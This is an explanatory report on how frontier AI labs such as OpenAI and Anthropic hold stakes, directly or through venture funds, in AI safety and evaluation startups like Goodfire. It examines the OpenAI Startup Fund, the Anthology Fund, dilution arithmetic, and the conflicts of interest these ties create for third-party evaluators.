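# Frontier AI Labs' Venture Funds and Equity Stakes in Safety and Evaluation Startups

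## What does it mean for an AI lab to own part of a safety startup?

Frontier AI labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Safety startups are young for-profit companies that sell tools or services for testing, securing, monitoring or interpreting AI models. Some have a frontier lab, or a fund connected with one, as a shareholder. Large technology companies often invest in small suppliers, and for most products outsiders have little reason to care. They have more reason to care when a lab owns part of a safety startup, because the startup may be selling assessments of the lab's own models.

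In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought shares in Goodfire, a startup that works on mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of neural networks to explain their behavior. The venture firm Menlo Ventures led the $50 million investment and took a board seat. According to Menlo's *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the investment by saying he considers interpretability one of the best bets for turning opaque networks into systems that people can understand and steer. Goodfire and Menlo did not mention any plan to assess Claude. But Goodfire builds its tools to work on any company's models, and if it published a finding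 about Claude, readers would have to decide how much less to trust it because Anthropic owns part of Goodfire.

### What safety startups sell, and who relies on a verdict

Some of these firms do red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model, for instance by searching for prompts that get it to help with a crime. Others run evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule that measure what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users under pressure. Interpretability tools examine the internal computations that lead to an answer, and monitoring software flags misbehavior while a model is in use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) name Gray Swan and Haize Labs among the specialists that test whether a model's safeguards hold up against jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get around them.

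A lab can buy a safety startup's products or services for its own use, as it would buy security software. If the product is poor, the lab finds out and stops paying. Third-party evaluation, in which an organisation outside the lab tests its models or reviews its safety claims, has further uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large labs, lists three: confirming a lab's safety claims, adding a method independent of the lab's own, and supplying expertise the lab lacks. A lab that wants extra expertise loses little by owning part of the company that supplies it. But confirmation is worth much less when the tester has a tie to the lab, because the lab could already vouch for itself.

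A single engagement can blur the line between independent evaluation and contract work. In November 2026 OpenAI chose four outside organisations, including Goodfire, to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as independent evaluation, but OpenAI also wrote that its own researchers would be the main audience for Goodfire's assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarked that this looked a lot like contract work.

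Several groups outside the labs might rely on an evaluator's verdict. Most businesses and government agencies that want to use a model lack the staff to test it themselves, and Brundage and colleagues argue that a shared outside assessment would spare each of them from trying. Insurers have trouble pricing harms from AI because they have little data, and some have excluded such harms from their policies. Regulators have an interest too. Labs that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to independent external evaluation so far as they can find qualified assessors. The EU AI Office held a workshop on what should count as qualified and independent, and reported on it in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The general public also lives with the results and has the least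 means of checking them.

Most of these readers cannot repeat the test. When a tester uses only a lab's public product, a sceptic can rerun the experiment, so it hardly matters who owns the tester. But the assessments that carry the most weight depend on access outsiders don't have, to unreleased versions of a model, training data, internal documents and staff. Readers can't replicate these assessments, so they have to rely on the tester's independence. Independence means freedom from ties that could bias a tester, or that would lead an informed outsider to expect bias. Expected bias matters because even an honest tester with a visible tie may fail to reassure anyone. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, treats independence as crucial to public trust in evaluation results.

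Owning shares is only one way a lab can be tied to an evaluator, and it is not possible for much of the field. Private evaluation organisations are typically non-profits, as Brundage and colleagues note, and non-profits have no shares to sell. But many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to a proposal for funding them published in Tech Policy Press. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid questions about the field's independence. For-profit firms can raise money from investors, including labs, to meet this demand.

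### How venture investing works

A startup usually raises money in rounds, selling new shares to investors each time. The first substantial round is the seed round, and later ones are called Series A, Series B and so on. In each round, one investor, the lead, normally negotiates the price and terms, and the others accept them.

Investors mostly buy preferred shares, which rank ahead of the founders' common shares when someone buys the company or it closes. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for a tenth of a startup, with the usual right to take its money back first. If a buyer then pays $40 million for the whole company, the investor takes $10 million instead of the $4 million that a tenth would bring. If the buyer pays $500 million, the investor converts to common shares and takes $50 million.

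A lab's percentage from an early funding round overstates its present holding unless the lab has kept buying, because each new issue of shares reduces the percentage held by shareholders who buy none of them. This is called dilution. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a Series B of $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that is the post-money valuation, meaning the company's value implied by the price of the round with the new money included, the new shares came to 150/1,250, or 12 per cent of the company. A shareholder who held 5 per cent before the round and bought nothing in it then held 4.4 per cent. If the figure excludes the new money, the new shares came to 150/1,400, or about 10.7 per cent, and the same shareholder kept a little under 4.5 per cent.

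The size of a stake is also a poor guide to influence, which depends more on contract terms. A large investor often receives a board seat, which carries a vote on major decisions such as the budget or a sale of the company. Another may get a board observer, who attends meetings and reads the papers but cannot vote. Information rights entitle a shareholder to accounts, budgets and other information. A small investor may have full information rights but no board seat, or no rights beyond those company law provides. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because private companies seldom publish their investment contracts.

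Much of the money comes through venture funds. Limited partners, such as pension funds, universities and wealthy families, supply a fund's capital. The general partner runs the fund, chooses the investments, and customarily keeps a yearly fee plus about a fifth of the profit. A strategic investor is an operating company that invests partly for business reasons, such as early access to a technology. A lab that buys a stake in a safety startup will usually be a strategic investor, even if it also hopes for a financial return.

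### Five routes to a tie

A lab can be connected to a startup's ownership without appearing on its list of shareholders. The table shows what usually applies to each type of connection, though a contract can change any entry.

| Route | Who bears the money risk | Who decides | Who receives information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own balance sheet | The lab | The lab's management | The lab, as shareholder |
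| A fund with the lab's name and other people's money | Outside limited partners | The general partner, who may come from the lab | The general partner; limited partners get summary reports |
| A venture firm's fund that the lab helps to run | The fund's limited partners | The venture firm, with whatever say its agreement gives the lab | The venture firm, and the lab if the firm may pass it on |
| Personal holdings of lab executives or directors | The individual | The individual | The individual, often very little |
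| A venture firm with shares in both lab and startup | The venture firm's limited partners | The venture firm | The venture firm, perhaps through seats on both boards |

Anthropic bought shares in Goodfire in 2025 using its own balance sheet. This is the simplest case, because the lab itself pays, can lose the money, and holds whatever rights the shares carry.

A lab's influence over a startup can be harder to judge when the investment comes from a fund that bears the lab's name. The OpenAI Startup Fund raised its money from outside investors, so OpenAI might have none of its own money in a startup even though people close to OpenAI chose the investment and followed the company's progress. Access to the startup's board papers matters more to its independence than the source of the money.

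When a lab partners with a venture firm on a fund, the uncertainty is over who chooses the investments. Menlo Ventures runs the Anthology Fund, which invested in Goodfire at the seed stage, and says it "co-leads" the fund with Anthropic. That could mean Anthropic votes on every deal, or that it only offers introductions and advice.

Personal holdings fall outside any rule that covers only what the company owns. An executive who privately owns shares in a testing firm and helps choose the lab's testers can gain by sending that firm work, even if the lab owns no part of it. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the non-profit evaluator received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Unlike the executive, these donors received no shares, votes or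 claim on future profits. Transluce still has reason to care whether they give again, which is presumably why it publishes the figures.

Common ownership by a venture firm is the least visible route and may be the most widespread, since a handful of firms finance much of the AI industry. Menlo, for example, has invested in both Anthropic and Goodfire. Such a firm has a financial motive to pressure a startup that tests a lab's models. If a firm had $1 billion of shares in the lab and $50 million in the startup, a report that lowered the lab's value by 1 per cent would cost the firm $10 million, a fifth of its stake in the startup. This motive is not evidence that any investor has actually pressured a tester.

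A startup can also be linked to the same lab by several routes. Goodfire has received money from Anthropic and from a fund that Anthropic helps to lead, and it has had a director from a venture firm that owns part of Anthropic.

### Which company owns the other

An AI tester may own shares in the company it tests, or the company may own shares in the tester. Discussions of conflicts of interest in AI testing often conflate these arrangements.

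A tester who owns shares in the company being tested has a direct financial reason to be lenient, because a damaging report lowers the value of those shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding any direct equity in the lab under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They don't extend the ban to the whole team because many people with the right skills hold lab shares, often from a former job, and excluding them could leave too few auditors. Former employees of a privately held lab may also be unable to sell their shares quickly. Some auditors will also own a small part of a lab indirectly, through an index fund or shares in another company that has invested in it.

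A lab's stake in the startup that tests it creates different financial incentives from an auditor's stake in the lab. A harsh report on the lab does not by itself lower the value of the startup's shares, and could raise it if customers came to see the startup as fearless. The lab is also unlikely to care much about the return. Two per cent of a company valued at $1.25 billion is $25 million, a small sum beside the value of a leading lab, which has far more to lose from a bad verdict on its models than from a poor year at the startup. The worry is that the lab could use its position as a shareholder to vote against the founders, learn of a finding early or decline to invest in the next round, and that the startup will fear it might. An auditor who owns lab shares can remedy the conflict by selling them, but a startup cannot sell the lab's stake and can buy it back only if the lab agrees or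 the contract allows it.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter that addresses this second arrangement. It concerns embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within a lab with access close to that of its staff. The signatories want these evaluators to be organisations that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern. A majority stake plainly fails that condition. Most venture investments are minority stakes, however, and it is less clear whether a 2 per cent stake with no board seat fails it, because a minority shareholder is not usually said to own the company.

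A rival of the lab being tested can also own part of the evaluator. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire before Goodfire began work at OpenAI in November 2026, and may still hold a stake. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard for third-party evaluations, forbids the company being evaluated from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so, although a competitor's shareholding must be disclosed. He adds that the public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The concern in such a case is that the evaluator will be too harsh rather than too lenient, since a rival might gain from a severe report.

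## What is the OpenAI Startup Fund, and who controls it?

OpenAI announced its Startup Fund on 26 May 2021, at Microsoft's annual conference for software developers. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches $100M AI Startup Fund to Propel New Ideas in AI* (2021), OpenAI planned to invest $100 million in a small number of early-stage startups in fields such as healthcare, climate change and education. The money would come from Microsoft and other partners.

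The fund soon exceeded that figure. VCBeast's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a directory entry summarising the fund's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), records a target of $150 million in October 2021 and a final total of $175.25 million by May 2023. These figures are commitments, which limited partners promise upfront and pay when the fund asks for the money. The May 2023 filing reported 14 investors, according to Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a newsletter article on the fund's paperwork. Microsoft is the only one that news reports regularly name, and the fund's website describes the rest as "other OpenAI partners".

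The fund had more than $325 million in gross assets (the value of its holdings before subtracting debts) by early 2024, according to SEC filings cited in The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. It is probably worth more now, because Harvey, a legal-software company in its portfolio, has since raised more than $750 million. That total comes from the funding rounds listed in *Ian Hathaway*, the investor database Signal's profile of the man who now runs the fund.

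The fund has also raised money outside its main pool through special purpose vehicles, each of which gathers money for one investment. These let the fund own more of a favoured company than its main pool could pay for. A fund that raises money privately files a notice called a Form D with the SEC. The *Form D* (2024) for the first vehicle is dated 2 February 2024, and the one for the second is dated 25 April. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's startup empire* counted five vehicles with $114 million between them. The fifth held more than $44 million of that, as TechCrunch had reported in *OpenAI Startup Fund raises $44M in its largest SPV yet*. VCBeast lists a sixth. Each vehicle may have different investors, but a Form D gives the number of investors without naming them.

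OpenAI says it put none of its own money into this first fund, and Quartz found the same statement on the fund's website. OpenAI contributed its name and technology instead. McKay noted in *Sam Altman Transfers Control of OpenAI Startup Fund to Ian Hathaway* that startups in the portfolio get discounts and early access to new models. Clark wrote in *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups* that these perks could tie a generation of young companies to OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud services. A startup that builds its product around an unreleased model depends on OpenAI's goodwill even if OpenAI owns none of its shares.

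### How Sam Altman came to own the fund

In February 2024, Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, according to federal filings. Companies usually own their venture arms, but neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit foundation owned this one. Altman owned the fund's general partner, while the money still belonged to the investors. He had raised the money himself and made the investment decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*.

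When the arrangement was more than two years old, OpenAI told Axios that it had used Altman's name because it wanted to start quickly and its unusual structure made his name the easiest to use. It said it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary.

Altman gave a more specific reason in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. He said that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that giving the role to anyone else on the team would have had adverse tax consequences (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). He also testified that he never received any money from the fund. The tax explanation fits OpenAI's earlier reference to its structure, though OpenAI had not mentioned tax in its reply to Axios.

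OpenAI has also said that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. That is unusual for the owner of a general partner, which customarily receives a fifth of a fund's profits. If the fund had sold everything at its early-2024 value, the gain over its $175 million of commitments would have been roughly $150 million, and the customary share about $30 million. Altman could have owned the general partner without a claim to that money if a contract assigned the profit share to someone else, such as the fund's staff. No such contract is public, so outsiders cannot tell who stood to receive the money.

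Control of the fund was valuable even without pay. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Axios asked what would have happened to the fund if he had not returned, and whether any contract would have stopped him from keeping it. OpenAI did not answer the second question. In principle, Altman might have kept choosing investments for the OpenAI-branded fund after his dismissal.

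Some directors had worried before then that Altman was using the fund "to skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure", according to a New York Times passage quoted by Nongaap. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire him, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund. She said he had at the same time presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

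McKay reported that OpenAI responded to concerns about the fund by saying an independent investigation after Altman's firing had found no wrongdoing by him over product safety or the company's finances. That does not address Toner's complaint about disclosure. A board could reasonably want to know that its chief executive owned the company's venture fund even if he earned nothing from it.

The fund is separate from Altman's personal investments, which are much larger. A list shown at the trial of Musk's claims against OpenAI showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that have done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). He testified that he recuses himself from transactions between OpenAI and those companies. The judge later dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to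 KTVU's *Live updates*.

### The handover to Ian Hathaway

A filing dated 29 March 2024 ended Altman's ownership and control of the fund, and Ian Hathaway took over. Hathaway had been a partner in the fund since 2021, overseen its accelerator programme for very young companies, and led investments including those in Harvey and the language-learning app Speak. OpenAI said the change gave "further clarity" to an arrangement it had already described as temporary.

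After the handover, the chief executive no longer controlled the fund, but it kept ties to OpenAI. Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund*, another directory entry, lists an OpenAI email address for Hathaway. F4 Fund's *OpenAI Startup Fund Research* lists Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, with him on the leadership team, though that directory contains visible errors. Ownership is harder to trace. A separate management company advises the fund, and FINTRX's *OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC* describes the company's owners only as a US entity and an individual.

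If Hathaway is an OpenAI employee, OpenAI has an employer's ordinary influence over him. Whether it could remove him from the general partner is not public, so the question that Axios asked about Altman applies to Hathaway too. Hathaway's duties to the fund may forbid him to share the startups' accounts and board papers with colleagues at OpenAI, or his agreements may allow it. To find out, a startup's customers would need to see the fund's agreement with its investors and the startup's agreement with the fund.

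### A second fund, reportedly with OpenAI's own money

In August 2026 the fund's managers filed papers for a second fund of $400 million, more than twice the size of the first. According to VCBeast's summary of the filing, the first sale was on 11 August, the offering is fully sold, and Hathaway is the general partner.

OpenAI had been planning a successor for years. Clark's *Who Could Lead OpenAI's VC Fund?*, apparently written in 2023, reported that OpenAI's representatives had told venture investors about a far larger second fund and wanted an established investor to lead it. According to Everything Startups, OpenAI was again said to be looking for an experienced venture capitalist in August 2026, so Hathaway may not run the new fund for long. These searches suggest that OpenAI has some power over who runs the funds, even though at the time of the first search it had no money in the existing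 fund and did not own its general partner.

The largest reported change is that OpenAI is the sole investor in the second fund, according to Everything Startups. VCBeast's entry states generally that OpenAI is not an investor, but that statement closely matches older descriptions of the first fund and may be out of date. Everything Startups' report is plausible but unconfirmed, because the fund's Form D filing does not identify investors.

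If it is right, OpenAI now has a conventional corporate venture fund. OpenAI would bear the losses and keep the gains, apart from any share for the fund's managers, much as it would if it bought the shares directly. The remaining difference would be whether OpenAI's management or the fund's general partner approves each deal.

Outsiders have trouble telling these channels apart. When a startup such as the biosecurity firm Red Queen Bio names OpenAI as a backer, that does not show whether the money came from the company or from a fund. OpenAI's accounts had leaked by June 2026, but *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) still described them as unusually opaque.

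### Could any company in the portfolio judge a model?

Most of the fund's known holdings are companies that sell applications built on AI models. Harvey makes software for lawyers, Cursor helps programmers write code, Speak teaches languages, and Ambience Healthcare sells tools to clinicians. The fund also backed Descript, a video editor. Cursor may have left the portfolio, since Fortune reported in June 2026 that Cursor's chief executive had sealed a $60 billion deal with SpaceX.

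Application companies assess models because they have to decide which ones to use. Cursor, for example, has to know which model writes the best code, and if it published a ranking, programmers would probably pay attention. Cursor's tie to OpenAI would be worth disclosing beside the results. According to Everything Startups, the fund does not require its companies to use OpenAI's models, which makes an honest comparison easier. But such a ranking would mostly measure usefulness, and a regulator could not use it to learn whether a model deceives its users or could help someone build a weapon.

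Everything Startups also lists the robotics companies 1X Technologies, Figure AI and Physical Intelligence. They need to test their own machines and have no evident reason to assess a lab's language model for outsiders.

Two holdings work on problems closer to AI safety. Adaptive Security trains companies' employees to recognise fraud that uses AI, such as a phone call in an imitation of their boss's voice. Signal records a $55 million Series A round in April 2025 and an $81 million Series B in December 2025, and co-investors included the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Bain Capital Ventures. Adaptive tests how people respond to an attack, but it has to know what current models can imitate to make its exercises realistic. It could therefore find that an OpenAI product made a convincing fraud easy, and publishing that finding would embarrass OpenAI, whose name the fund carries.

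Valthos works on biodefence, which means detecting and responding to biological threats. F4 Fund records a $30 million round for the company in October 2025. Its expertise could help judge whether a model gives dangerous assistance to someone trying to make a pathogen, which is one of the assessments outsiders are least able to repeat. But building biological defences is a different business from testing models, and the OpenAI Startup Fund's backing does not show that Valthos has tested any for OpenAI.

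Humanloop would be the closest thing to an evaluation company in the fund's portfolio, if the fund invested in it. VCBeast lists it as a holding, but Everything Startups does not, and nothing else confirms the investment. Humanloop made software that businesses could use to test and monitor their own language model applications. Its customers ran the tests and used the results themselves, whereas a third-party evaluator would examine a frontier lab's model and report to the public.

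The fund's publicly identified holdings include no third-party evaluator of frontier models. The fund may still have backed one, because the public lists are incomplete. F4 Fund counts 44 investments, several times the number that Everything Startups names. On present evidence, Adaptive Security and Valthos are the confirmed holdings with the most relevant expertise, and either would have to start evaluating frontier models before its ties to OpenAI could cast doubt on a published evaluation of OpenAI's models.

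## How do the Anthology Fund and Anthropic's Goodfire stake work?

Anthropic launched the Anthology Fund, its closest counterpart to the OpenAI Startup Fund, with Menlo Ventures in July 2024. Anthropic did not supply the capital. In its launch announcement, it described the fund as a $100 million initiative "financed by Menlo", whose own investors include foundations and endowments.

Anthropic contributes technology and staff time. At the launch, each startup in the fund was to get $25,000 of free credits for Anthropic's models, along with access to its products and research. By the following summer, the package had grown to $30,000 of Anthropic credits plus $100,000 for Amazon's cloud service, according to Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025). Founders also go to talks by Anthropic's technical leaders, some held at its headquarters. They do not have to build on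 Claude.

Investments start at $100,000, and Menlo may lead a round or join another firm's. Menlo Ventures' launch page for the fund, *Powering AI Innovation*, listed five areas of interest: AI infrastructure, new applications in fields such as healthcare and law, consumer products, trust and safety tooling, and technology that benefits society. Menlo wanted the safety tools to be profitable as well as useful.

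### Who chooses the investments

The launch page suggests that Menlo has the final say over the fund, which Menlo claims to "co-lead" with Anthropic. All six investors named on the page were Menlo partners, and founders who applied were to meet Menlo's team, go through due diligence and then receive a decision. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Mike Krieger, then its chief product officer, were to play a supporting role by working closely with the Menlo partners and helping host events for the startups.

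Anthropic's interests still affect which companies get money. In its August 2025 update, Menlo listed three kinds of investment the fund makes, including "Supporting investments in companies with strategic benefit to Anthropic". Two months later, Menlo partner Deedy Das (2025) wrote in *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update* that the fund backs startups that have a strategic partnership with Anthropic. The fund can therefore finance a useful supplier or partner without Anthropic spending anything itself.

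Menlo and Anthropic have a private agreement, or at least an understanding, about how the fund works. Its terms would show whether Anthropic can veto a deal and whether Menlo may share the startups' accounts with Anthropic. Without seeing those terms, outsiders can say only that Menlo appears to decide on deals and that it takes Anthropic's wishes into account.

### What the fund has bought

Menlo counted more than 30 companies in the fund's portfolio in August 2025 and more than 45 that October. By June 2026 the total had passed 60, according to Menlo Ventures' *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026). The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026) reported that the fund had by then invested about $250 million, two and a half times the sum announced at the launch. That averages about $4 million a company, although the fund probably wrote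 many small first cheques and a few much larger ones.

Three of the companies have found buyers. Microsoft bought Fintool, which makes software for financial analysis, and Cursor bought Graphite, which makes tools for programmers. In May 2026 Cisco announced that it intended to buy Astrix Security, a cybersecurity firm.

Trust and safety tooling was one of the fund's five announced areas, but Goodfire is the only clear safety startup among the companies Menlo has singled out in its updates. Most of the others sell applications, such as Wispr Flow's voice dictation or Abacus's software for tax teams. Chai Discovery builds models for drug discovery. OpenRouter gives developers one interface to many companies' language models, and Turing supplies AI labs with talent, data and tools. Both deal with the labs, but neither's main business is assessing frontier models. Menlo has publicly discussed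 only a fraction of the portfolio, so the rest may include other safety firms.

### What Goodfire does, and for whom

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to a profile by Contrary Research. McGrath had earlier started DeepMind's interpretability team. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Its purpose is to advance humanity's understanding of advanced AI.

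Goodfire's first product, a platform called Ember, came out in December 2024. As a language model works out an answer, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't readily interpret. Goodfire collected activations from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, and used them to train a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to a recognizable idea, such as conciseness or sarcasm. Ember's users can see which features are active and turn them up or down to change the model's behavior.

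The same method can help testers. Red-teamers ordinarily have to search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, but with Ember they can strengthen the features connected with harmful content and see what the model produces. Ember's early users included the red-teaming firm Haize Labs and Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models. Goodfire's tools may therefore contribute to other organisations' assessments.

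Testing is only part of Goodfire's business. When it announced its Series B in February 2026, Goodfire was putting more effort into training, and had used interpretability to make one language model hallucinate half as often. It also studies scientific models. Goodfire worked with Prima Mente, a company that had built a model of how cells regulate their genes, to identify a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. At the time of the announcement, its partners included Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, which does biology research.

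Interpretability research needs access to a model's internals, which largely determines which labs' models Goodfire can study on its own initiative. Besides Llama, it has worked on R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download. Menlo Ventures wrote in April 2025 that no other lab had managed to interpret R1. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit research institute, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behavior in a model to individual training examples. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 had published the data and code for that stage of training as well as the model.

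Goodfire has published research on models from Meta and DeepSeek, which both compete with its shareholder Anthropic. Its funding announcements do not mention any work on Claude. Anthropic keeps Claude's internals private and Goodfire could not examine them without its permission, so the omission is not a sign of favouritism. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) pointed out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders do not know how well Goodfire's methods would work on models with private internals.

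Goodfire's paid work for frontier labs is harder to trace. When it raised its Series A, Goodfire said it was starting research projects with frontier model developers. Contrary Research later wrote that Ember supported internal evaluations at several such developers. Neither named the developers, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was one of them. The clearest case of Goodfire working for an Anthropic competitor is its assignment inside OpenAI, which began in November 2026.

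### Goodfire's three funding rounds

Goodfire raised a $7 million seed round in August 2024, about two months after its founding. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round and Menlo took part, according to *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024). Goodfire's announcement did not mention the Anthology Fund or Anthropic. Menlo did not say until April 2025 that its seed investment had been one of the fund's first.

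Menlo then led Goodfire's $50 million Series A in April 2025, and Anthropic joined the round. AIM Research's article *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* puts Anthropic's contribution at $1 million, or 2 per cent of the round, which is the only figure available. Goodfire and Menlo did not give an amount in their announcements.

AIM Research also wrote that Anthropic's $1 million came through the Anthology Fund, which is almost certainly wrong. Menlo, which runs the fund, called the purchase Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire listed Anthropic by name among its investors, as did Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised Goodfire on the deal. The claim also doesn't fit the fund's design, since money from the fund would have been Menlo's, not Anthropic's.

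The fund may have bought Series A shares in Goodfire at the same time as Anthropic, which would likely explain the mix-up. Menlo's August 2025 update listed Goodfire among the Anthology companies in which Menlo had increased its investment that quarter.

The $150 million Series B followed on 5 February 2026, led by B Capital. Anthropic probably did not take part. The press release, published in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), names five returning investors besides B Capital, including Menlo and Lightspeed, and three new ones "and others". Anthropic could be among the others, but a startup has good reason to advertise such a backer. Before the round, Goodfire's *Customer Stories* page described the company as backed by "Menlo, Lightspeed, Anthropic and other leading investors".

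Anthropic could have stayed out without selling its stake. It has not announced a sale, and in November 2026 The Information still described Goodfire as backed by Anthropic.

Goodfire is the only safety startup in which Anthropic is publicly known to have bought shares directly. Anthropic could have bought shares in others without announcing it. When it registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it became obliged to tell investors about matters important to its business, but a holding of a few million dollars is far too small to count.

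### How much of Goodfire does Anthropic own?

The size of the stake depends on Goodfire's valuation in April 2025, and published figures differ. Contrary Research gives $200 million and AIM Research gives $250 million, and neither specifies whether that includes the new money. The figures are consistent if Goodfire was worth $200 million before the round, because the $50 million it raised would bring the total to $250 million. That is the most natural reading, but no one involved has confirmed it.

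On that assumption, $1 million bought 0.4 per cent of the company. If the Series B valuation includes the new money, that round diluted the stake by 12 per cent, to 0.352 per cent, worth $4.4 million at the round's price.

The table repeats the calculation for two other possible values. The lowest value applies if the $200 million already included the new money, and the highest applies if Goodfire was worth $250 million before receiving it.

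| Post-money value, Series A | Anthropic's stake in April 2025 | Stake after the Series B | Worth in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.50% | 0.44% | $5.5 million |
| $250 million | 0.40% | 0.352% | $4.4 million |
| $300 million | 0.33% | 0.293% | $3.7 million |

If the $1.25 billion excludes the new money, the middle estimate rises slightly, to $5 million. If Goodfire also created new shares for its employees, as startups often do when they raise money, every estimate falls slightly.

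The stake is not financially important to Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that investors had valued it at $965 billion, about 219,000 times the middle estimate of the stake's value, $4.4 million. Its revenue was then running at $47 billion a year, or $4.4 million roughly every 50 minutes. The $1 million investment figure is somewhat doubtful because it rests on one article that got the source of the money wrong. But even if Anthropic had invested ten times as much, the stake would have been worth $44 million, less than 0.005% of Anthropic's own value.

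Anthropic also holds far too few Goodfire shares to win a shareholder vote, and it is unclear whether those shares carry votes. Anthropic itself has issued non-voting shares, mostly to strategic business partners, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Goodfire has not disclosed whether Anthropic negotiated information rights.

### Menlo's double position

Menlo has much more at stake in Anthropic's relationship with Goodfire than Anthropic does, because Menlo is one of Anthropic's biggest venture investors. It invested over $1 billion in Anthropic for nearly 1.5 per cent of the company, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026), a Reuters report published by VCCircle.

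Bloomberg's sources valued this holding at about $14 billion in June 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and Reuters then put the holding at over $20 billion. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) cites CNBC's figure of about $25 billion at the offering price of $83 a share.

Menlo raised much of the money for its Anthropic stake through a special purpose vehicle, which reports put at either $500 million or $750 million, and the investors in that vehicle will take most of its gains. The rest of the stake is spread over four of Menlo's funds, according to *Menlo Ventures Sees IRR of 40%+ on Recent Funds* (Renbarger, 2026). Renbarger adds that Menlo has put ten times as much into Anthropic as into any other company in its history. Menlo's reputation and its ability to raise new funds now depend heavily on how Anthropic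 does.

Menlo's stake in Goodfire is small by comparison. Its exact size is not public, but the Series A terms give a rough ceiling for the shares Menlo bought in that round. If Menlo had supplied the entire $50 million, which it did not, at a post-money valuation of $250 million, it would have bought a fifth of Goodfire. The Series B would have diluted that to 17.6 per cent, worth $220 million in February. A 1 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price from the offering price would cost Menlo and its investors more, about $250 million. Including the seed and Series B purchases would raise the ceiling somewhat, but the Goodfire stake would still be comparatively small.

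Lightspeed led Goodfire's seed round and took part in both later rounds, and CNBC also put its Anthropic holding at about $25 billion. Two of the venture firms that have backed Goodfire from the beginning therefore hold Anthropic stakes worth far more than their Goodfire stakes.

Neither firm can direct Anthropic. A company owned by Anthropic's co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors. The only investor on Anthropic's board comes from another firm, Spark Capital. Menlo's interest in Anthropic is therefore almost entirely financial. Menlo has much less money in Goodfire, but it obtained a board seat there.

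Deedy Das took that seat in April 2025. He was also one of the six Menlo partners listed on the Anthology Fund's launch page, so his job included working closely with Anthropic's leaders to support startups. He later wrote the fund's updates and appeared at its events with Anthropic staff. As a director, Das owes loyalty to Goodfire, and he is not known to have put Anthropic's interests ahead of Goodfire's. But he would be in an awkward position if Goodfire's board discussed a damaging finding about Claude or a contract with one of Anthropic's competitors.

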